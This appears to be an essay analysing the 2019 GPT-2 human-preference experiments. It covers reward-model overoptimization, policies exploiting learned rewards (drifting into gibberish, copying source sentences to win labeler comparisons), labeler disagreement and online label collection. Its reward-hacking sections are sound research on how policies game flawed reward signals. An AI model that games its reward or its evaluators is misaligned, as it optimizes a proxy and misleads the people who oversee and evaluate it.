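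The GPT-2 policies for the style tasks trained against frozen reward models without any obvious trouble, unlike some Atari policies, which exploited theirs. The KL penalty is a likely reason. The GPT-2 policies stayed within about 10 nats of the model whose outputs the labelers had judged, so they rarely wrote text of a kind that the reward model had not seen. Those Atari policies started from scratch and had no comparable limit.

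### Measuring the damage

Many researchers had noticed exploitation by 2022, but few had measured it carefully, because that would have required a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

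The true score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the original model, much like the last column of the table above. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning approximately followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a small decrease in $b$ can let the policy move much further before the true score declines. With larger reward models, $a$ stayed about the same while $b$ changed smoothly, and the policies achieved better true scores.

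Random errors in the reward model could not explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Training would favor some outputs only because their noise was high, but the true score would still rise, though more slowly than the learned one. The true score can fall only if the reward model is wrong in a more systematic way, as it is about the nonsense in the example.

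Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to how much the policy exploited the reward model's errors. The larger policy wrote better text from the start and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model, and the gap between learned and true scores was almost the same. Two sizes are not enough to establish a general rule.

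Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty helped less than the GPT-2 samples would suggest. A penalty increased the learned score that a policy could reach at a given distance, but not the true score. It affected the true score in the same way as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their settings. It is compatible with what happened in 2019. The policy without a penalty had nothing to keep it from drifting into gibberish, but someone reading samples during training might have stopped it while the text was still cheerful.

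Later methods still have this problem. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found the same rise and fall, which the same formula fitted well. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Small models may therefore be convenient for studying exploitation, because their mistakes are cruder and easier to spot.

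How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many labels the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated the problem as picking the best of many random outputs whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that moves $K$ nats from the original model can improve average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The labels set a second limit, because comparing $M$ pairs provides information about at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of $N$ random outputs is on average at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The smaller limit applies, so moving further than roughly $\log M$ nats brings no benefit and increases the risk of exploitation.

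To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula based on the theory explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held for all three sizes and for noisy labels.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on the choices made in 2019. The 5,000 comparisons for a style task each had four outputs, so they covered at most 20,000 texts. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9, close to the cheerful policy's target of 10 nats. The match is partly luck, because the theory leaves out much of what happens in a real model and labels for one excerpt are only partly relevant to another, but it suggests that the target was reasonable. Twelve times as many labels would have raised the limit by only about 2.5 nats.

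### Which failures needed a fluent model

Reward-model exploitation clearly passes the precedent test. Policies exploited learned rewards in Atari games in 2018, and before that a network with about 60,000 parameters exploited a chemical formula's score. Exploitation also passes the replication test, since Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with a reward model of only 3 million parameters. They excluded two even smaller reward models because these could barely predict the large model's choices. Their replication still relied on a fluent policy and pretrained networks, so the Atari experiments are better evidence that exploitation requires neither.

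The policy trained without a KL penalty started as a fluent model, but its fluency contributed nothing to the final output, a string of unconnected words. A simple program that swapped words at random and kept every change that raised the classifier's score could probably have found something similar. The failure required a classifier that scored unusual text incorrectly and a search thorough enough to find the error.

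The KL penalty depends on a fluent original model because it can only preserve what that model already does well. If the original writes nonsense, a model kept close to it will too. A tiny network was good enough for melodies, but English stories required one with extensive pretraining.

The sign-flip bug is harder to classify because the mistake could happen in any program, but the result that made it memorable required a model that could write. In Pong, a reversed sign would produce a player that loses every point, and the researcher would fix the code and forget about it. Here, the output was coherent, offensive and exactly the opposite of what the labelers had asked for.

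Even so, the model may not have needed to be large. Radford and colleagues had already steered a network with fewer than 100 million parameters from writing favorable reviews to writing unfavorable ones. A direct replication would reverse the reward in OpenAI's released code, keep the KL penalty unchanged and train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on the cheerful labels. It would cost around $140 on eight rented V100s, about the same as any other style run.

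Modest compute was therefore enough to discover these failures, but measuring them took more. Gao and colleagues needed a 6-billion-parameter model to stand in for people and many training runs to fit their curves. A small group in 2019 could have shown that a policy eventually ruins its own text, but would have had trouble predicting when this would happen with a reward model a hundred times larger than its own.

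## Summaries that copied the source

The summarizers' main fault was copying, and the KL penalty could do little about it because the original GPT-2 already copied. Ziegler and colleagues trained the summarizers on two datasets. One contained Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary after "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The other, CNN/Daily Mail, contained news articles with human-written summaries.

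To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of each text. Labelers saw only summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, cut off at that break. During training, a summary without such a break got a fixed score of −1. The main policies learned from up to 60,000 online labels and not from the human-written reference summaries, which the researchers used for comparison.

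| Policy trained on 60,000 online labels | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries by the zero-shot model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Share of texts won against the reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Share of texts won against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The researchers judged the summaries themselves, counting one as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The paper's text gives the policy's accuracy as 90% and 95%, but the counts in its table come to 87% and 97%. The counts are more reliable, since no whole number out of 30 makes 95%. With so few texts, a gap of several percentage points means little, but the difference between 26 and 6 is clear.

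One of the articles is about a solar-powered plane stuck in China. The zero-shot model wrote a single sentence of its own about bad weather. The trained policy copied two long sentences from the article, including the detail that an "overnight pit stop" had turned into a stay of two and a half weeks.

The policy was selective about which openings it copied. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "ok". On news articles, the share fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label and a colon, such as "Fully charged:". Ziegler and colleagues called the policies "smart copiers", but the zero-shot model also avoided such openings, so they could not tell whether the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

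### Two explanations for the copying

The accuracy explanation is that copying is the easiest way to avoid saying something false. The labelers' instructions called a summary bad if it included information that was not in the text. For news, they also called it bad if it included a quotation that did not appear word for word. They did not mention copying. (According to the paper, labelers also had to penalize redundancy, but the printed instructions do not mention that either.)

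The zero-shot model copied about 8% of its sentences when summarizing news articles and 4% when summarizing Reddit posts, according to OpenAI's published figures. If a summary has three sentences and each is copied independently, about two thirds of the news comparisons and a third of the Reddit ones would include at least one copied sentence. So even labels on the original model's outputs gave the reward model many chances to learn that copied sentences were usually true and usually won comparisons.

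The KL penalty also did little to discourage copying. On the same assumptions, a policy that copies every sentence, and otherwise chooses as the original model would, has a KL divergence from that model of about 7.5 nats on news articles and 10 nats on Reddit posts. At the penalties the researchers used, this reduces the reward by 0.75 and 0.3 points respectively. Since the scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, copying only had to score moderately higher than GPT-2's usual summaries to outweigh the penalty.

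OpenAI suspected that labelers saved time by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". A reader can recognize a copied sentence by matching a few words, while checking a paraphrase means finding each of its claims somewhere in a source of up to 500 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues admitted that they had failed to detect and penalize this shortcut, which they blamed partly on the difficulty of quality control during online data collection.

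Both explanations predict that labelers would prefer a copier to the zero-shot model, but they differ on the reference summaries. These rarely copied, and the researchers found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers who cared only about accuracy should have had no strong preference between an accurate copy and an accurate paraphrase, while labelers who also cared about quality should have preferred the references.

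Each cell in the table below gives the figure for Reddit posts first, then the figure for news articles. The supervised model is a GPT-2 trained to imitate the reference summaries. The combined model had the same training and then learned from 60,000 human comparisons.

| Opponent of the trained policy | Sentences copied | Accurate out of 30 | Texts won by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 4%, 8% | 6, 6 | 96%, 91% |
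| Supervised model | 3%, 16% | 8, 19 | 97%, 80% |
| Combined model | 6%, 30% | 11, 20 | 80%, 74% |
| Reference summaries | 1%, 3% | accurate, in the researchers' opinion | 96%, 84% |
| Lead-3 | all | not judged | 45%, 40% |

On Reddit, the policy beat the accurate reference summaries exactly as often as it beat the zero-shot model, although four fifths of the zero-shot model's summaries contained something false. Accuracy apparently did not help the references there. It may have helped them a little on news articles, where they did better than the zero-shot model but still lost to the policy five times out of six. Lead-3 beat the references on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and it beat the supervised model at exactly the same rates.

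Copying predicts the labelers' choices better. The researchers compared the trained policy with the five opponents in the table, and lead-3 with three of them, on both kinds of text. In all 16 comparisons, labelers preferred the set of summaries that copied more.

Length may also have contributed. The policy's summaries had to be at least 55 tokens long, while a Reddit user may sum up a post in a few words that make little sense without it. Since the instructions asked for summaries that made sense on their own, this difference could account for part of the 96%. It does not explain the news results well, because the reference summaries for news articles average 56 words, about as long as the policy's.

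The labelers' shortcut of choosing copied summaries may have been sensible at first. Someone who has read hundreds of GPT-2's summaries knows that anything it rephrases is probably wrong, so the shortcut saves a lot of time. It fails only when a person wrote one of the summaries.

### A reward model that was right about its labelers

The copying is a case of labeler exploitation, like the robot that held its gripper in front of the camera. The reward model had learned that labelers liked copied sentences, and they did like them when they judged the finished policy. There was therefore no error in the reward model for better training to correct. The researchers wanted summaries that conveyed the main message of a text, but the judgments they collected were closer to a measure of how much a summary matched its source.

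Fresh labels could not fix the copying, since the policy that copied so heavily had received them throughout training. Labelers preferred its summaries to those of a policy trained on 60,000 offline labels for about 65% of texts of each kind. In Pong, labeling the policy's current behavior revealed that the endless rally was a failure. In summarization, fresh labels reinforced the policy's behavior because labelers liked it.

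Deducting reward for copied sentences, which a program can easily detect, would reduce copying but make summaries less accurate unless something else kept them true. The combined model copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, but almost two thirds of its Reddit summaries and a third of its news summaries were inaccurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed their meaning. Böhm and colleagues recount that in 2018 other researchers rewarded a summarizer for using words that were not in the source, and people rated its summaries below those of the best existing systems.

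The researchers would have made a different choice if they had relied on ROUGE. The combined model scored higher than the pure copier on both kinds of text, but labelers preferred the copier on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. Replacing an automatic measure with human judgment was supposed to make the reward better reflect what people want from a summary, but in this case it favored copying even more strongly.

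### Earlier summarizers copied too

Copying was a known problem in summarization before anyone used GPT-2 for the task. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) trained a recurrent network on 287,000 news articles and their reference summaries. The network had 21.5 million parameters, about a thirty-sixth as many as the GPT-2 in the preference experiment. Training took a little over three days on one Tesla K40m GPU, which is well within modest compute.

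Their network, called a pointer-generator, can either write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. The probability that the next word is $w$ is

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1 - g)\,A(w)$$

Here $g$ is the weight on choosing a word from the vocabulary instead of copying one from the article, $V(w)$ is the probability of choosing $w$ from the vocabulary, and $A(w)$ is the share of the network's attention on the places where $w$ appears in the article. Suppose the name "Thiem" is not in the vocabulary, so the network can produce it only by copying. If $g$ is 0.17 and 60% of the attention is on "Thiem", the network produces the name with a probability of $(1 - 0.17) \times 0.6$, or about 50%.

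During training, $g$ rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, so the network seemed to be learning to generate words rather than copy them about half the time. When it wrote summaries on its own, the average fell to 0.17, and it copied 35% of its sentences whole, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries. See and colleagues thought the difference arose because the network was given the earlier words of the reference summary during training, but only its own earlier words afterwards. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (2019) reports a similar figure, with 30% of summary sentences copied whole.

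The pointer-generator also fell just short of lead-3 on ROUGE, scoring 39.5 against 40.3 on single-word overlap. See and colleagues pointed out that ROUGE rewards safe choices such as keeping the original wording. For an article about people smugglers, "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a reasonable summary but would score zero if it shared no words with the reference. Two years later, Kryściński and others wrote in *Neural Text Summarization* that the best models still only slightly outperformed lead-3.

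The result was therefore only partly precedented. Anyone who followed summarization already knew that models copy, that copying protects them from errors, and that lead-3 is hard to beat. But the pointer-generator copied because its designers had given it a way to do so and because imitation broke down once it had to continue from its own words. It had no labelers to exploit. An observer could also have attributed lead-3's strong results to ROUGE and expected human judges to correct them. The 2019 experiment showed that hurried human judges can have the same bias.

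### A reward learned from 2,500 summaries

Böhm and colleagues came closest to repeating the GPT-2 experiment with fewer resources. They used existing ratings of summaries for 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article had five summaries, one written by a person and four by earlier systems, including the pointer-generator. Five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1, and the researchers treated the average as the summary's true quality.

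They then trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries of an article had the higher rating, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for pairs of clips. Five summaries make ten pairs, so the collection contained 5,000 pairs, as many comparisons as OpenAI used for a style. BERT, a pretrained network from Google, turned the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small network on top turned these into a score. They trained only the small network and kept BERT fixed.

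The reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings, compared with 0.29 for the single-word version of ROUGE. The researchers also tried reward models without BERT, a pretrained language model. The best of these, a small model that still used pretrained word representations, reached 0.40, which is better than ROUGE but considerably worse than the model with BERT. This is better evidence about pretraining than anything available for the style tasks, because it compares reward models trained on the same human judgments.

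The researchers used the learned reward to train two summarizers. The first could only select whole sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. The second selected sentences and then rephrased them. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles at 2.20 on average when it was trained with the learned reward, up from 1.75 when it was trained with ROUGE, although its ROUGE scores fell.

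Rephrased summaries therefore got lower ratings than copied ones, though the comparison is rough because different people rated them on different articles. Böhm and colleagues attributed the gap partly to factual errors. In one article, the boxer Mayweather had arrived almost two hours late for a workout, and his opponent Pacquiao promised to be on time. In the summary, Mayweather made the promise. These results support the accuracy explanation and show that a group with a fixed BERT and 2,500 rated summaries could see the advantage of copying.

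But neither summarizer could have discovered the labelers' shortcut. The first could only copy. In the second, a separate network rephrased the sentences and did not learn from the reward, so the reward could change which sentences the summarizer used but not whether it paraphrased them. Böhm and colleagues also deliberately built in part of what lead-3 does by adding half a point of reward for each of the article's first three sentences that the extractive system selected. They chose this bonus after checking by hand which one gave good summaries.

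GPT-2 could copy, paraphrase or invent, and the reward determined which it did more often, so the shift towards copying was visible. Observing such a shift did not require a large model, since the pointer-generator's weight $g$ could also have moved in either direction. A small group could have trained a pointer-generator on a reward like Böhm and colleagues' and counted the copied sentences before and after training.

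### The run that did not copy

Hugging Face made the only attempt to reproduce the copying with OpenAI's own code. Its run on Reddit posts, almost certainly with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, raised the reward but did not produce a smart copier. The team wrote that "the agent overfits somehow".

The model may have copied because it was too small. Unlike the pointer-generator, GPT-2 has no built-in copying mechanism, so it must have learned to copy in pretraining. The reward model also has to detect that a sentence in the summary matches one several hundred tokens earlier, and a smaller network may be worse at this. If so, the replication test would count against the explanation that the model was too small.

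A rising reward with poor summaries looks more like reward-model exploitation, though. A policy can exploit the labelers' preference for copying only if the reward model has learned that preference well enough to reward copying. If the reward model were bad, because of its size or for any other reason, it would therefore hide the effect of that preference.

Several other differences could be the cause. Hugging Face had to replace lost data, and the labels came from the larger model's summaries, which may have differed from the smaller policy's. The run also used offline labels, and OpenAI had reported that these performed poorly for summaries. Offline labels are probably not the main cause, because on Reddit posts the large policy's average ROUGE score was 11.1 with offline labels and 11.2 with online labels.

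With one run, nobody can separate these causes from bad luck. Five more runs would cost about $15,000 at Amazon's price, but a researcher could do a cheaper check without training a policy. They could train the small reward model on the labels, then use it to score lead-3 summaries and reference summaries of new posts. If it consistently scored lead-3 higher, it would have learned the labelers' preference, and the problem would be in training the policy. By the same arithmetic as for the other stages, training a 124-million-parameter reward model on 60,000 labels would take a single V100 about an hour at a quarter of its peak speed. Until someone does this, the failed run is very weak evidence about the size of model needed.

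### Whether false summaries had to be plausible

The best argument that this lesson needed a model like GPT-2 is that its inventions read like real summaries, so labelers could catch them only by checking the source. If the summaries that did not copy had been gibberish, labelers could have rejected them at a glance and would not have needed a shortcut. On this view, lax checking can do damage only once a model is good enough to mislead people.

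The argument is right about the mechanism but wrong about how large the model has to be. See and colleagues trained a version of their network without the copying term. It had 21.5 million parameters and trained on one GPU for less than five days. When an article reported that Nigeria's new president was confident of thwarting criminals, the network wrote that his administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy". Summarizing a report on a tennis match, it gave the wrong score and named a player who had not taken part. A reader who had not seen the articles would have had little reason to doubt either summary. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Kryściński and others had found inconsistencies in 30% of the summaries they tested from supervised models.

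These small models had limits that GPT-2 did not. They needed hundreds of thousands of reference summaries for training, while GPT-2 could attempt a summary without any. They also repeated themselves and sometimes wrote nonsense, such as "he says the country has long nigeria and nigeria's economy". Labelers could often have rejected the worst outputs without checking them against the source, so they might have been less tempted to favor copied text as a shortcut. Pretraining probably made the problem more common and extended it to a wider range of texts, but a small group working on news articles could have encountered it in 2017.

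A simpler experiment without a neural network could have shown the mismatch. Lead-3 is a few lines of code, and the reference summaries came with the data. OpenAI's labelers chose lead-3 over the references on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Each of these comparisons took 3,072 judgments, which would cost about $1,000 at two minutes each and $10 an hour.

The experiment would have shown the preference that any good policy would learn, though not a policy learning to exploit it. Its result is less certain than it appears from OpenAI's numbers, because OpenAI's labelers had already learned to distrust anything that was not a copy. New labelers who had never read the details GPT-2 made up might not have had this habit, and could have preferred the reference summaries.

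## Labeler disagreement and live data collection

Nobody knows whether new labelers would have preferred copied summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues did measure how often their own labelers agreed. During data collection, five labelers answered the same question for 5% of the questions. The researchers later sampled 100 of these questions, all with outputs from the original GPT-2, and two of the researchers also answered each one. The table shows how often two people picked the same output out of four.

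| Who made the choices | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, researchers agreed with labelers 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries, but in the appendix those are the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The appendix is more likely to be right because it lists every kind of pair with a margin of error, so whoever wrote the main text probably copied the wrong row. The mistake matters for the summaries because it hides the fact that labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers.

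### What the agreement rates imply

Suppose every question has one best answer. Each person picks it with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two people then agree if they both find the best answer or both make the same mistake:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{3}$$

The researchers' 62% agreement on cheerful continuations implies a $p$ of about 0.78, and the labelers' 38% implies about 0.56. So if the model is right, a typical labeler picked the wrong continuation about 44% of the time.

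The same reasoning predicts that a researcher and a labeler should agree 47% of the time on cheerful continuations, close to the measured 44%. For Reddit summaries, where $p$ is about 0.77 for researchers and 0.65 for labelers, it predicts about 52%, but the measured figure is only 38%. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The labelers were apparently looking for something different in a summary than the researchers were, which fits their habit of choosing copied sentences.

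The model assumes that everyone in a group is equally reliable, but pairs of labelers would also agree 38% of the time if about 60% of labelers were as reliable as the researchers and the rest clicked at random. It also assumes that every question has a best answer, but two people who never make mistakes would agree 62% of the time if half the questions had an obvious answer and the other half were four-way ties. Ties can't explain why labelers agreed less than researchers, though, because both groups answered the same questions.

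### Three causes of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from careless or inconsistent work. One way to detect it is to ask a person the same question twice, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in their translation study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, their students averaged 0.40 when they rated single translations again and 0.51 when they compared pairs again. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences among raters from variation that arises while they work.

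People can also disagree because they want different things. If one summary has a wrong name and another leaves out the main point, two careful readers may see both faults and still choose differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in two collections of chatbot responses, one with about 10,000 pairs and the other with 12,000. Annotators had conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In the samples of these conflicts that the researchers examined, the most common cause was disagreement over how long or detailed a response should be, which played a part in 38% and 44% of cases. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. These shares are rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

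Using expert labelers does not necessarily reduce disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that experts rated AI responses differently because they followed different clinical philosophies. An average of their ratings may represent a treatment approach that none of them would recommend.

The third cause is that the outputs may be too similar to tell apart. All four outputs in a 2019 comparison normally came from the same policy. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, or 0.5 for news, which improved the text but reduced its variety by making the model choose its most likely tokens more often. The problem probably got worse during summarization training, because four summaries that copy from the same article can easily contain the same sentences. The agreement figures don't show this, since they cover only the original model's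 outputs.

Labelers have to choose even when they see no difference between the options. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices reflect no preference, although the usual method treats every choice as evidence of one.

Similar outputs can also hide real differences between people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose between responses written to express different values, and their preferences varied widely. The researchers then sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models in the ordinary way. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, so most sets gave no way to tell whether a person preferred one. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the share to 60%. The original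 GPT-2 could not have followed such an instruction reliably, but OpenAI could have generated 20 outputs per prompt and shown labelers the four that differed most.

### What more labels can fix

Averaging works well against independent mistakes. If each labeler finds the best of four outputs 56% of the time, the most popular choice among three labelers is right about 66% of the time, and among five about 76%, which makes five labelers almost as reliable as one researcher. A reward model also averages, but over similar questions that different people answered once.

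Averaging votes can't correct a preference that most labelers share. If 60% of them favor copied summaries, a majority of five will favor copying 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. More votes make the result look more certain, even though labelers are just as divided. When outputs are nearly identical, extra votes add cost and only confirm that neither is better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. This was true even when the models were trained on every individual answer, which could in principle have taught them to give similar scores to both responses when annotators were split. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each response were better at identifying the pairs where annotators disagreed.

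Ziegler and colleagues proposed instead that labelers describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, so they would not have to decide which fault is worst. Two labelers who name different faults may still agree that both are real. Labelers' work would also be easier to check, because a made-up fault is easier to spot than an odd choice among four flawed summaries.

Asking labelers for corrections takes more time per answer and requires a different training method, since the reward model's loss formula needs a choice rather than a written comment. Ziegler and colleagues cited a 2019 dialogue project in which Hancock and others asked people what a system should have said and trained it to imitate the answers. Corrections would not settle every disagreement, because a reader who likes detail and one who likes brevity may correct the same summary in opposite directions.

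### Catching careless workers

Low agreement makes bad workers hard to identify. Suppose a company checked its workers on 50 Reddit questions against a researcher's answers. Someone clicking at random would match 12 or 13 answers and a typical labeler would match 19, but luck often moves either score by three or four. If the company dismissed everyone with a low score, it would lose honest workers and keep some careless ones.

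Honest freelancers should have found Scale AI's test questions easier, since trusted labelers had agreed on the answers. The company kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and used it to decide how often to test them. It sometimes also compared freelancers' answers with a small set of answers from the researchers.

This system mostly measured agreement with the trusted labelers. If they preferred copied summaries too, a freelancer who did the same would have passed. The tests also contained only outputs from the original GPT-2, so they looked just like the real questions at the start of training but became recognizable as the policy changed. Once the policy copied nearly everything, a worker who saw four paraphrases could guess that the question was a test and take more care.

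In an earlier version, labelers rated each output from 1 to 10. A rating can convey more information than a choice, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and a worker could pass the tests by giving almost everything a 7 or an 8. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's new outputs. Comparisons avoid some of these problems, because a labeler who would rate everything generously can still pick the best of four.

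### Labeling while the policy trains

In online collection, labelers had to keep up with a policy that was changing as they worked. According to OpenAI, it typically took about 30 minutes from generating a sample to getting a label back. The program set a target for the number of labels it should have at each point in training. If $N_0$ is the number at the start, $N$ the final number and $t$ the completed fraction of the 2 million episodes, the target was

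$$l(t) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - (1-t)^2\right]$$

The program should have three quarters of the additional labels by halfway through the run, presumably because mistakes in the reward model have more time to distort the policy's training if they aren't corrected early. The program retrained the reward model 19 times at evenly spaced label counts, so most of the retraining also took place in the first half.

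Training paused whenever labels fell behind the target. To prevent this, the program kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for an answer. If labelers answered 1,000 questions every half hour and each summary comparison took two minutes, nearly 70 people would have had to work at the same time, and collecting 60,000 labels would have taken 30 hours. This is only a rough estimate, but a small group would have had trouble finding that many labelers, even if it had the GPUs.

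The fast turnaround left little time to check the answers. By the time Scale had identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The researchers often did not notice a drop in label quality until after a run was over, sometimes long after. Software faults also caused delays. When one appeared in an online run, the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it, switch back, and then repeat the process for the next fault.

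### Whether live labels were worth it

Live labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. They seemed to help with summaries, but the paper gives conflicting figures. Its introduction says labelers preferred the online Reddit policy to the offline one 71% of the time, while the results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. Sampling error with 1,024 posts is only about three points either way, so the 71% and 64% probably come from different evaluations or different versions of the policy. The table is the safer source because it reports all the comparisons together.

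Each figure also depends on a single training run per method. Comparing policies trained on different numbers of labels suggests how much runs can vary. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 online labels beat the 15,000-label policy 79% of the time but beat the 30,000-label policy only 40% of the time. On news articles, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one 62% of the time and lost narrowly to the 15,000-label one. Doubling the number of labels should not make a policy worse, so chance variation between runs can apparently shift a result by at least ten points. A lead of 14 or 15 points on both datasets is therefore only moderate evidence for online collection.

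The comparison was also less favorable to offline collection than it could have been. Ziegler and colleagues initially expected online labels to be crucial, so they asked Scale for the same fast turnaround in the offline experiments. They tested whether it matters which model's outputs people judge, but not whether slower, more careful offline labels would have been better.

For future work, the researchers proposed collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trained. Between rounds, Scale would have days rather than minutes to check the answers, and the researchers could rebuild the reward model without changing the rest of the program.

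Batches also leave time to choose which outputs to label, such as those the reward model is least certain about. That could avoid paying for labels on near-identical outputs, though a reward model may also be uncertain because people themselves disagree. Better quality control was possible, since OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reported that labelers agreed with researchers nearly as often as researchers agreed with each other.

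### A precedent from translation

Labelers disagreed to a similar degree in a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, published a year before the GPT-2 experiment. Their translation system was a recurrent network rather than a large pretrained language model. The students in that study had agreement scores of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. On a similar scale, OpenAI's labelers scored about 0.17 on cheerful continuations and 0.28 on Reddit summaries.

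The students described some of the same difficulties. Those who compared translations said it was hard to choose between two that were similar or equally bad, and those who rated single translations had trouble weighing different kinds of errors against each other.

Agreement on the ratings improved to 0.28 when the researchers adjusted for each student's tendency to give high or low scores. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent of the 16 students raised it to 0.51. For comparisons, keeping the five most consistent of 14 students raised it to 0.39. But the higher agreement did little for the translations:

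| What the reward model learned from | BLEU score of the translations |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 |
| Comparisons by all 14 students | 27.8 |
| Ratings by all 16 students | 28.1 |
| Ratings by the eight most consistent students | 28.1 |
| Automatic scores for the same translations | 28.2 |

Replacing the students' ratings with consistent automatic scores gained only 0.1 points. The system reached 32.5 when it could get an automatic score for every translation it produced. In this experiment, the small number of judged translations was apparently a much bigger limitation than disagreement between the judges. That is a reason to doubt that cleaner labels alone would have made a large difference in 2019, although the online shop's ratings were too unreliable to help at all. The improvement didn't come from the ratings alone, because the reward model also trained on 90,000 automatically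 scored translations of other texts.

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) later argued, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, that ratings had proved more reliable than comparisons in this work. This is true only after the adjustments, since the raw figures were almost equal. They also wrote that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences in the GPT-2 experiment. The appendix table shows that OpenAI had, at least for two tasks, but it doesn't show how often each labeler gave the same answer when asked again. OpenAI could have measured this by asking each of five labelers the same 100 questions twice. At two answers a minute and $10 an hour, the 1,000 answers would have cost about $83 in wages, and they would have helped separate careless work from real differences of judgment.

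### Whether it took GPT-2

Labeler disagreement clearly passes the precedent test, and later work suggests that it does not depend on model size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied responses from chatbots much more capable than GPT-2, but chance-corrected agreement was still only 0.27 in one collection and 0.39 in the other. People disagree because of how they work, what they want and how similar the options are, and all of these causes can be present with a small model. With more fluent models, people may disagree about which text is better rather than which is least incoherent.

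Online collection also had a precedent in the 2017 work on games and robots, which used very small networks. A small model might even make the delay worse, because it trains faster and its policy changes more during the half hour that people need to return a label. Gwern's 23 rounds of rating and training were in effect batched collection, run on two gaming GPUs with the smallest GPT-2. He showed that one person could run the procedure at home, but he didn't replicate its benefits, since his labels failed to improve the tunes.

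A small group would have found it harder to learn whether online labels are better than offline ones. That requires several runs of each method, and each online run needs a fresh set of human judgments. OpenAI did not repeat its own comparison. Five pairs of style runs with 5,000 labels each would need 25,000 online labels, plus 5,000 offline labels shared by all the offline runs. At Gwern's estimate of eight cents per answer, the labels would cost about $2,500, which a small group might have been able to afford. For summaries, with 60,000 labels per run, the same design would need 360,000 labels and cost about $120,000 at two minutes per label and $10 an hour.

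## Better labels or larger models: what later experiments separated

Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for the copied summaries. If they were right, better labels should have led to better summaries from a model of the same size. OpenAI tried again within a year and got much better summaries, but it had changed both the labels and the model size.

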